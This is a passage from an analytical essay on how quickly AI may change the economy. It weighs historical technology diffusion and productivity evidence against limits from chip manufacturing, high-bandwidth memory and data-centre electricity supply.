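Part of this shortening comes from the limits of the data. The records stop in 2023, so an invention from 2009 can't show a delay of more than 14 years, and countries that have yet to adopt it aren't counted as slow adopters. The two-year average delay for 4G mobile networks is based on how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Solar power (56 years) and electric cars (37 years) are recent exceptions, and both involve a lot of equipment. Still, the internet's six-year delay is far shorter than the longest delay the records could show, so much of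 the shortening is probably real.

AI has already spread faster than the trend, with ChatGPT available in more than a hundred countries within months of its launch in November 2022. But these delays measure when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before it is heavily used. Even after adopting a technology, developing countries use it on average about half as intensively as rich ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for newer ones, although mobile networks have since reversed the pattern.

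### Old techniques in use

The historian David Edgerton thinks most people date technologies wrongly. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that histories of technology are histories of invention, and that they pass over what people in each period used. A history organised by invention would put the horse in the nineteenth century. Yet the German army, famous for its tanks, took more than 600,000 horses when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. They pulled much of its artillery and supplies because Germany was short of trucks and fuel.

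Old techniques last because a new one has to be better by enough to justify the change. This is why water wheels stayed in use after Watt's steam engine appeared. Devine heard from a former employee of a Maine shoe factory that had used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962, more than sixty years after the introduction of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

Edgerton applied this to AI when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 19 December 2017 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence (QQ213–223)*, 2017). He traced the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", then fashionable for AI, back to 1948, when the American writer Harry Elmer Barnes used it for a revolution that atomic energy and supersonic transport were supposedly about to bring. He then read out a speech from 1963 in which the British politician Harold Wilson said that computers already had powers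 of memory and judgement far beyond any human being's, and that machine tools could now reproduce themselves. Edgerton advised assuming, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that "most of this rhetoric is just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

He also told the committee that people invent far more techniques than they can use, so societies have to reject most of them. If AI multiplies the number of inventions, choosing among them will become a bigger job, as it already has with Google DeepMind's predicted crystals.

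Wilson was wrong about what the computers of 1963 could do, and office employment kept growing for decades afterwards. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of contrary evidence Edgerton allowed for, at least about ability. It doesn't refute Edgerton's point about use, because an astonishing technique can still spread slowly.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy on this kind of history. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish four steps that public debate often treats as one, and think each has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

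The first step is *invention*, meaning new AI methods such as language models. Invention is limited because some knowledge exists only in people's heads or has to come from real-world experiments, which can be slow, expensive or unethical.

Next, someone has to make a product. A model that usually succeeds may still fail too often to sell. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Developers had to drive millions of miles to find rare dangers, and they could expand only as fast as the safety record allowed.

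*Early adoption* comes next, and it is slow where mistakes are serious. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to test the next product for longer.

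The last stage is *adaptation*, when firms change how they work, professions change their training and legislators change the law. This corresponds to rebuilding the factory, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take longest.

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that AI helps or harms people when they deploy it, and that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to a changed society. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improved its own design would not remove them. As an example, they cite *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on the other side of the debate. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

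They describe the restated thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That is fair, but the weak claim does not support the strong one, that the process will take decades. Someone can accept that invention, products, adoption and adaptation are separate steps and still expect all four to take five years. The estimate of decades depends on how long adoption and adaptation take, and the best evidence for that is how people are using AI now.

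### How much people use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compare how quickly people adopted AI and earlier technologies, counting from the first mass-market product. Their starting points are IBM's personal computer in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. In August 2025, not quite three years after ChatGPT appeared, 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, code or images. The internet had reached 30 percent three years after its starting point, and the personal computer had reached 20 percent.

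The gap is smaller at work. About 37 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs in August 2025, while about 25 percent used a computer at work in 1984. The two figures come from similar points after each product's launch, but the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, whereas ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a phone or computer. That price difference might explain the whole gap.

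Having used AI is also different from relying on it. In the same survey, workers used generative AI for only 5.7 percent of all working hours, though this had risen rapidly from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. OpenAI's own users were slow to try its better models. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that fewer than 1 percent of free users, and 7 percent of those on the standard paid plan, had been using reasoning models on a given day. Those models had been out for almost a year, and users could select them from a menu without any new equipment. Once the company began choosing the model for users, the shares rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of those on the paid plan.

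Firms report less use than workers do. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from about 4 percent in autumn 2023 to about 10 percent in September 2025. Later that year the bureau asked about AI in any business function instead, and the figure was around 17 percent. Most American businesses are tiny, and a count of firms treats a restaurant the same as a bank. Employees also often use AI without their firm having decided to adopt it.

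All these figures are at least a year old, and use has grown since. They still show that people adopted AI faster than they did the computer or the internet, but used it for only a small part of the working day.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

The growth economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This became known as the *Solow paradox*. American output per hour grew by only 1.36 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, and growth did not clearly speed up until 1996–2001, when it averaged 2.43 percent a year.

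Crafts thinks the paradox is smaller than it looks. In his table, computers and telecommunications account for 0.68 of that 1.36 points, half of all growth in the years Solow was writing about. Steam never contributed more than 0.38 points. American statisticians adjust computer prices generously for quality, which explains perhaps 0.2 points of the gap but still leaves computers ahead. Computers were adding a good deal to growth, but other sources had weakened, and people had expected more.

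Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a further explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day. The firm buys a new system, and ten employees spend two years redesigning the work around it full-time, so output falls to 90. When the ten go back to their jobs, the firm makes 120 units a day.

Measured output per employee goes from 1.0 to 0.9 to 1.2, a dip followed by a rise, roughly the shape of a J. But the ten people were producing something during those two years, namely a better way of working. Statisticians mostly don't count that as output. If they valued it at what the ten would otherwise have made, productivity would not have dipped at all. Later the statistics err in the other direction, because they credit the whole rise to current efficiency, when some of it is the return on the earlier work. Brynjolfsson, Rock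 and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would have put American productivity in 2017 about 16 percent above the official level. (They measured output per unit of labour and capital combined.)

A failed technology starts with the same dip, which weakens the J-curve as a defence of AI. A firm that spends two years reorganising around a useless system also falls from 100 units a day to 90, and then returns to 100. Telling a successful technology from a failed one before output rises requires checking whether firms are redesigning their work and whether those that started first are pulling ahead.

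In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of the range of the past two years and close to the average since 1947. Productivity grew more slowly in Solow's day, faster in the late 1990s, and much faster in the factories of the 1920s.

AI could still be contributing. The workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey reported time savings equal to 1.6 percent of all working hours. If they had turned all of that into extra output, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth since ChatGPT appeared, which is too little to stand out from its normal ups and downs. The real effect may have been smaller, because people can spend saved time on other things and are bad at judging how much they saved. In a trial METR ran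 in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but self-reported savings are still weak evidence.

### Could AI install itself?

There is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to buy motors, wire their buildings and eventually replace the buildings themselves. People can use AI through computers and internet connections they already have, and a developer can give every customer a better model overnight. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories, which have no close equivalent for AI, except perhaps old software.

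AI may also do the complementary investment itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI agent can read a firm's manuals, write the code that connects its databases, test the result and draft new procedures. It could also prepare the safety evidence a regulator wants. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that improving a model's design doesn't remove limits outside it, but an AI could work on those limits directly. If old firms are too slow, new ones that use AI from the beginning can take their customers. The first factories designed around group drive were new ones too, and a software firm is much cheaper to start than a factory.

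How much AI shortens this delay depends on how much of the work of adapting it can speed up. Suppose a firm spends 60 percent of its adaptation time on analysis, programming and writing, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The total time falls to 46 percent of what it was (0.06 + 0.40), so a forty-year transition takes about eighteen years. The rest goes on tasks such as negotiating with staff, waiting for contracts to end, deciding who is liable for mistakes and building enough of a record to trust the system. If those tasks make up only 10 percent of the original time, the same AI cuts forty years to under eight. Nobody has measured the real proportions, and the disagreement between people who expect years and people who expect decades is largely about them.

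Google is an early test under favourable conditions, because it has skilled staff, its own models and strong reasons to use them. Its programmers adopted AI within months, but its overall model development did not speed up significantly. This case supports the first half of the objection but, so far, not the second.

Better evidence would come from ordinary firms, especially large old ones. If AI can integrate itself, the time between buying a system and measurable savings should fall from years to weeks, and firms should need fewer consultants and engineers for each system they install. The share of working hours in which people use AI or agents work without them should rise steeply in hospitals and insurers as well as in software companies. A company could test this by giving AI agents the authority to reorganise work in a randomly chosen half of its branches, then comparing output per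 hour with the other branches a year later.

AI's effect on the economy would appear last in national statistics. A single good quarter would be weak evidence, because output per hour also jumps when firms lay people off in a recession. But if output per hour grew 4 percent a year for three or four years, with employment steady and the largest gains in the industries that use AI most, that would be hard to explain without AI. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026 while growth stays near 2 percent into the early 2030s, the people who expect AI to take decades to change the economy will have the much stronger case.

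## How chip production limits computing power

Copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer can send a better model to every customer overnight, but only if there are enough chips to run it. A new chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to build. Chip supply also limits how fast models improve, because developers have made each generation better largely by training it with more compute.

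In 2012 AlexNet learned to recognise images on two chips designed for video games. Eight years later Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what more compute buys, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). If $L$ measures how badly a language model predicts the next word and $C$ is the compute used to train it, then, for a well-chosen size of model,

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent cut. Cuts of this size have accompanied large gains in ability. Each further cut takes another tenfold increase in compute, so steady improvement by adding compute requires exponential growth in chips.

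Training a model takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion values and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. One Nvidia H100 chip, doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would have taken about 3,000 years, and 16,000 of them would have taken about ten weeks.

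Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth came from buying more hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that computing power doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost doubled every year. Computing power per dollar therefore rose only about 26 percent a year.

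### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

Chips once improved much faster than that for the same money and electricity because of the physics of shrinking transistors. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, turns a current on or off. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor $\kappa$.

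The electric field stays the same, so the charge $Q$ on the gate shrinks with the gate's area, by $\kappa^2$. The current that moves this charge falls only by $\kappa$, so the transistor switches $\kappa$ times faster. If it switches $f$ times a second at a voltage $V$, it uses power

$$P = QVf,$$

which falls by $\kappa^2 \times \kappa / \kappa = \kappa^2$. Its area also falls by $\kappa^2$, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With $\kappa = 1.4$, engineers could fit twice as many transistors in the same space and run them 40 percent faster without using any more electricity.

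This ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, in proportion to

$$10^{-V_t/S},$$

where $V_t$ is the voltage at which it turns on. $S$ is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature, because it depends on the heat energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. Lowering $V_t$ by 120 millivolts therefore multiplies the leak by up to a hundred. The insulation under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, and electrons were passing straight through it.

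Once voltage stopped falling at about one volt, shrinking and speeding up a transistor as before no longer reduced its power use, so fitting twice as many on a chip doubled the heat. Chipmakers therefore mostly stopped raising speeds. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 25 million cycles a second in 1989 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 150-fold increase, but reached only 6.2 billion over the next twenty years.

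Engineers could still make transistors smaller, so Moore's law continued, but they used the additional transistors to do more calculations at the same time. Most programs gain little from this, but neural networks benefit greatly because they consist mainly of huge multiplications that can be split into independent parts. This is why AI developers started using graphics chips.

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than under Dennard's rules. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020). Two generations of scaling under Dennard's rules would have produced an eightfold increase.

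Some of the recent gains in chip speed can't continue either, because they came from using fewer binary digits for each number. Halving the digits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have already gone from 32 to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

### Designing and printing a chip

Several companies can design a good AI chip. Nvidia's chips accounted for about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also have their own. Google took only 15 months to design, build and install its first AI chip, the TPU, in the mid-2010s. Chip design did not limit supply in 2026. Almost all the designers have their chips made by the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), with Huawei the main exception.

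To make the chip, TSMC projects its pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The process is called *lithography*, and the smallest feature it can print in one exposure is about

$$d = 0.3\,\frac{\lambda}{A},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $A$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Older machines use ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres with $A = 1.35$, which gives 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with $A = 0.33$ it gives 12.

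Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. The source therefore has to be extremely bright. A laser hits some 50,000 falling droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these 165-ton machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. Its output depends on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

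### How long extreme ultraviolet took

Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made by this kind of lithography in 1986. By 1990 researchers at Bell Labs in the United States had printed features of about 50 nanometres. In 1997 a group of chip companies led by Intel began paying American national laboratories to develop the technique, and the laboratories finished a full-scale prototype in 2001. At the time, Intel expected to use the technique in production from about 2005.

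ASML delivered its first two demonstration machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. Their light sources produced only a few watts, but a factory needed about 250. Progress was so slow and expensive that in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped pay for the research. ASML reached 250 watts in 2017. Samsung began production in late 2018 and TSMC in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's images and about 14 years later than Intel had planned.

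The physics was clear early on. Most of the time went into making near-perfect mirrors, suitable coatings, and a light source bright and reliable enough to run all day. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. More money earlier might have sped up the work, but the industry could already print fine patterns with older machines by exposing a wafer several times. The 33 years is therefore how long a very hard manufacturing technique took when companies could manage without it, and an urgent effort might take less time.

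The next step in lithography is also slow. ASML shipped the first machine with a larger aperture of 0.55, called High-NA, to Intel at the end of 2023. TSMC plans to start using such machines in 2030, when its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects them to be mature and cheap enough, according to *台积电法说会* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 on TSMC's October call with investors. TSMC would then be adopting an improved version of a working machine more than six years after the first one shipped, so any new lithography that matters much before the early 2030s probably already exists as a prototype.

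### Factories, memory and packaging

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the calculating. According to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, building and equipping a new chip plant takes two years or more. In October 2026, TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way and had just announced an extra plant in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

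*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and says chipmaking equipment is also scarce. TSMC has reasons to talk up demand when investors are nervous, but it is spending $60–64 billion in 2026 on plants that would sit idle if its demand forecast were wrong.

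Production of AI chips could grow faster than chip production as a whole because it started from a small share. The four big American designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they could outbid makers of phones and laptops for the rest. This can continue for only a few years. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total supply stayed the same, its share would rise from 12 percent to 96 percent in three years. TSMC is adding advanced capacity, which gives AI chips more room to grow, but once they use nearly all of the supply, AI computing power can increase only as plants expand and each wafer yields more of it.

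An AI chip also needs very fast memory close by. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion adjustable values that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes 0.87 milliseconds, while the calculations for one user's next token take less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Operators therefore serve hundreds of users at once, so that each reading of the model serves all of them. AI agents are harder to serve because the chips must also hold each agent's long record of earlier steps in memory.

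Manufacturers provide this speed with *high-bandwidth memory*, which stacks memory chips on top of one another and joins them with vertical wires. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. High-bandwidth memory was the main bottleneck in 2026. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of designers' spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

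Estimates of how long the memory chip shortage will last vary widely. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's new plants until at least late 2027. SK Hynix says the shortage could last through 2030, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. In October, the company had contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. A month later it had sold out through 2029, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Ate the Memory Market*. Both accounts can be true only if buyers signed many contracts in November or the later account includes looser commitments.

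The memory shortage persists even though chipmakers have the money to expand. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity that year. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can start up. Memory makers have also been hurt by past gluts. SK Hynix lost money as recently as 2023, and *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, July 2026) describes investors' fears of another glut. If memory makers hold back for that reason, the shortage will last longer than it would from manufacturing limits alone.

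The last step in manufacturing is *packaging*, which joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does nearly all of it for leading AI chips. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it eased quickly as TSMC's capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that advanced logic will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

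Production takes time even when every plant has spare capacity. TSMC makes the logic chips about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packages them about 8 weeks before. Installing them in a data centre takes another few weeks, or up to three months. Chips from a wafer started in December 2026 will therefore first be used in the spring or summer of 2027, provided the site has electricity.

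### What 2.5-fold growth gives

Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter. In October 2026, it estimated that this total grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin.

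Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every nine months and increases 39-fold ($2.5^4$) over four years. At the 2023 rate, it would have increased about 1,300-fold over the same period.

Even a 39-fold increase over four years would require a large rise in spending. Computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 32 percent a year, so spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to supply the rest. Over four years, that would multiply spending by 13. Companies were on course to spend roughly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, and 13 times that is around a tenth of the world's output. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold each year would only triple over the four years.

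The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips if it uses a larger share of them. In February 2025 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that companies had sold the equivalent of about 6.7 million H100s by then, so the site had about 3 percent of the total. The table assumes that the largest run starts with 3 percent and that the stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

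| Share in the largest run after four years | Growth of the run over four years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 39 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 percent | 130 times | 3.4 times |
| 30 percent | 390 times | 4.4 times |
| 48 percent | 625 times | 5 times |

For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, until late 2030, one developer would have to put nearly half of the world's AI chips into one training run. Those chips belong to rival companies, sit in hundreds of places and are mostly used for other work. Using a tenth of them is easier to imagine, and training compute would then grow 3.4-fold a year. Once the share of chips used in one run stops rising, training compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

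The developers as a group face the same limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the total grows 2.5-fold, a 20 percent share would reach 100 percent in about three and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because the stock of chips would keep growing and developers could still find better methods.

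Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The capacity measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, both of which newer designs have improved. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

Demand has probably grown even faster. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, though it had only rough proxies, such as Google's traffic. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. That is better evidence of scarcity than chip sellers' forecasts, because chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

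### Better algorithms instead of more chips

People who expect fast progress reply that developers can get more out of the chips they have. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, slightly more than the present growth in chips. If both trends continue, the combined gain would be about sevenfold a year, or 2,400-fold over four years. If training methods keep improving at that rate but no new chips are added, the gain over four years would be 61-fold.

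The cost of running a model has fallen faster. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year for a given ability, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI has found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for particular test scores, so the estimate depends heavily on the test chosen.

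Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, which cuts sellers' profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, tried to exclude both effects and estimated that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. Their results on other tests were similar but much noisier.

Better methods can reduce the chip time needed to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1, a model of roughly similar ability from five months earlier, took about 31 million on chips of similar speed. V3 used only a small part of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

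But these algorithmic gains have partly depended on having more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements one at a time in small models. They could account for less than a tenfold gain, while the estimated total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as models get bigger, especially the transformer. With a fixed supply of chips, many of those gains would have stayed small.

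Researchers also found these improvements while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly, so nobody knows whether a threefold yearly gain would continue if that supply stopped growing. A software-only singularity depends on whether such gains can continue without more chips.

China offers a rough test of how far methods can make up for limited hardware. Since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up there, compared with 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Yet in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and only six or seven months behind the best closed models.

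That is a short delay for such a large difference in hardware, which suggests that a chip shortage alone need not hold a developer back for long. But Z.ai could learn from methods that others had already discovered, and Chinese companies can train on the output of American models. The leading developers have nobody to copy, so a shortage would probably delay them more.

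## How electricity and construction limit data centres

A developer with enough chips still needs a data centre to run them in. Engineers measure a data centre's size by the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity.

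According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware needed about 1,037 MW, and it had overtaken Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose hardware needed about 946 MW. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 may still be larger. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20 to 40 percent to the hardware's power needs at peak.

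### From empty land to a running data centre

A large data centre needs a site, permits, a grid connection, transformers, a source of power and cooling. The transformers lower the voltage of the incoming line to a level the equipment can use. Cooling is necessary because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

| Requirement | Recent lead time |
|---|---|
| Building on a chosen site | 2–3 years |
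| Air-pollution permit for a large American gas plant | up to 1 year from a complete application |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |
| New high-voltage line or substation | about 4–6 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Cooling | under 6 months to install one array at Colossus 2 |

The figures for connections, transformers and turbines come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its 32 member governments. The time for the building comes from O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), which also reports that new lines take roughly twice as long. The permit figure is the deadline that the US Clean Air Act sets for regulators. The cooling figure comes from satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and excludes the time between ordering and receiving the equipment.

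Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the total time is close to the longest item in the table, not the sum. The longest item is often the grid connection.

Connections take so long partly because the grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry each new load safely, and may have to build more lines. There is also a backlog of studies. In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had requested 63 GW of connections by December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026, although the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, but the operator still has to process their applications, which delays the serious ones.

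### Sixteen percent a year

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, a little over 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030. That is the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The implied growth factor is

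$$\left(\frac{1000}{485}\right)^{1/5} = 1.156,$$

or about 16 percent a year. AI accounts for most of the increase. O'Sullivan reports that more than three quarters of the 120 GW of data-centre capacity the IEA expects by 2030 will power AI servers.

By contrast, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by 150 percent a year. That rate covers only newly sold chips, whereas the rate for electricity covers all the power that data centres use, including those that stream films and host websites. Rapid growth in chip sales raises this total slowly because the total is already large, and conventional data centres still used more than two thirds of it in 2025.

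That doesn't explain the whole gap, because AI-focused data centres considered alone are also growing much more slowly than 2.5-fold in the IEA's projection. In *Key Questions*, which came out earlier in 2026 and had a slightly lower total of 950 TWh, their use rises from about 150 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, or 25 percent a year. Better chips account for some of the remaining difference. The amount of computation leading AI chips do per watt has risen by 30 to 40 percent a year. If electricity use grows by 25 percent and efficiency by 35 percent, computing power grows by a factor of

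$$1.25 \times 1.35 = 1.69$$

a year. The projection therefore has room for computing power to grow about 1.7-fold a year, which is much less than 2.5-fold.

If the total computing power in use grew 2.5-fold a year with the same efficiency gains, AI would need about 3,300 TWh in 2030, around a tenth of the world's current electricity use. This estimate is probably too high, since AI-focused data centres used only 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while computing power grew much faster. But even if their electricity use grew by 50 percent a year, they would use about 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than twice the IEA's figure.

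The IEA expects AI's expansion to slow down, and electricity is only one of the reasons. Its model starts from expected shipments of AI chips, which rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and also accounts for the memory shortage. The 1,000 TWh is therefore not an estimate of the most electricity the world could supply to data centres.

Efficiency could improve faster than 35 percent a year, because better software also saves energy. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. Meanwhile, users have started giving AI harder tasks. The IEA estimates that an AI agent reasoning through several steps can use around 50 watt-hours on one task, roughly 200 times as much as the typical Gemini prompt.

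### Smil on slow energy transitions

Vaclav Smil, who found that most technologies improve by only a few percent a year, also thinks that energy systems change slowly. In *Energy Transitions* (2010), he measured how long new fuels took to gain a large share of the world's energy supply. Coal supplied about 5 percent in 1840 and reached 50 percent around 1900. Natural gas reached 5 percent around 1930 and took about 55 more years to reach 25 percent. A new fuel needs mines or wells, pipelines, ports and machines to burn it, and owners seldom replace the ones they have early because they last for decades.

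Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil* summarises a 2026 talk in which Smil applied this view to AI. Forecasters commonly expect the United States to need about 50 GW of new capacity by 2030, which is what 50 cities of a million people use. Smil doesn't think small nuclear reactors can supply it, because it would take 1,000 of them at 50 MW each and no Western country had one in commercial operation. Technology companies had agreements for 45 GW of these reactors by the end of 2025, but the IEA doesn't expect the first to open until around 2030.

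Smil expects AI to run largely on fossil fuels. The IEA's outlook supports this for the two largest markets. Kitson reports that by 2030 gas will supply around 60 percent of the electricity for American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half for Chinese AI data centres.

The history of fuels is a poor guide to how fast data centres can grow. Coal took sixty years to go from 5 to 50 percent of the world's energy supply because it had to displace wood across much of the world. Data centres don't need an energy transition, because they can use electricity from any source and will need about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030.

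Smil's stronger point is that the extra demand will arrive within a few years and in a few places. O'Sullivan reports that just 93 large AI sites under construction will need around 50 GW, about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. Smil also warns against extrapolating AI's demand, because chips will become more efficient and some of the forecast growth is hype. Both make an electricity shortage less likely, which weakens his own case.

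### America and France

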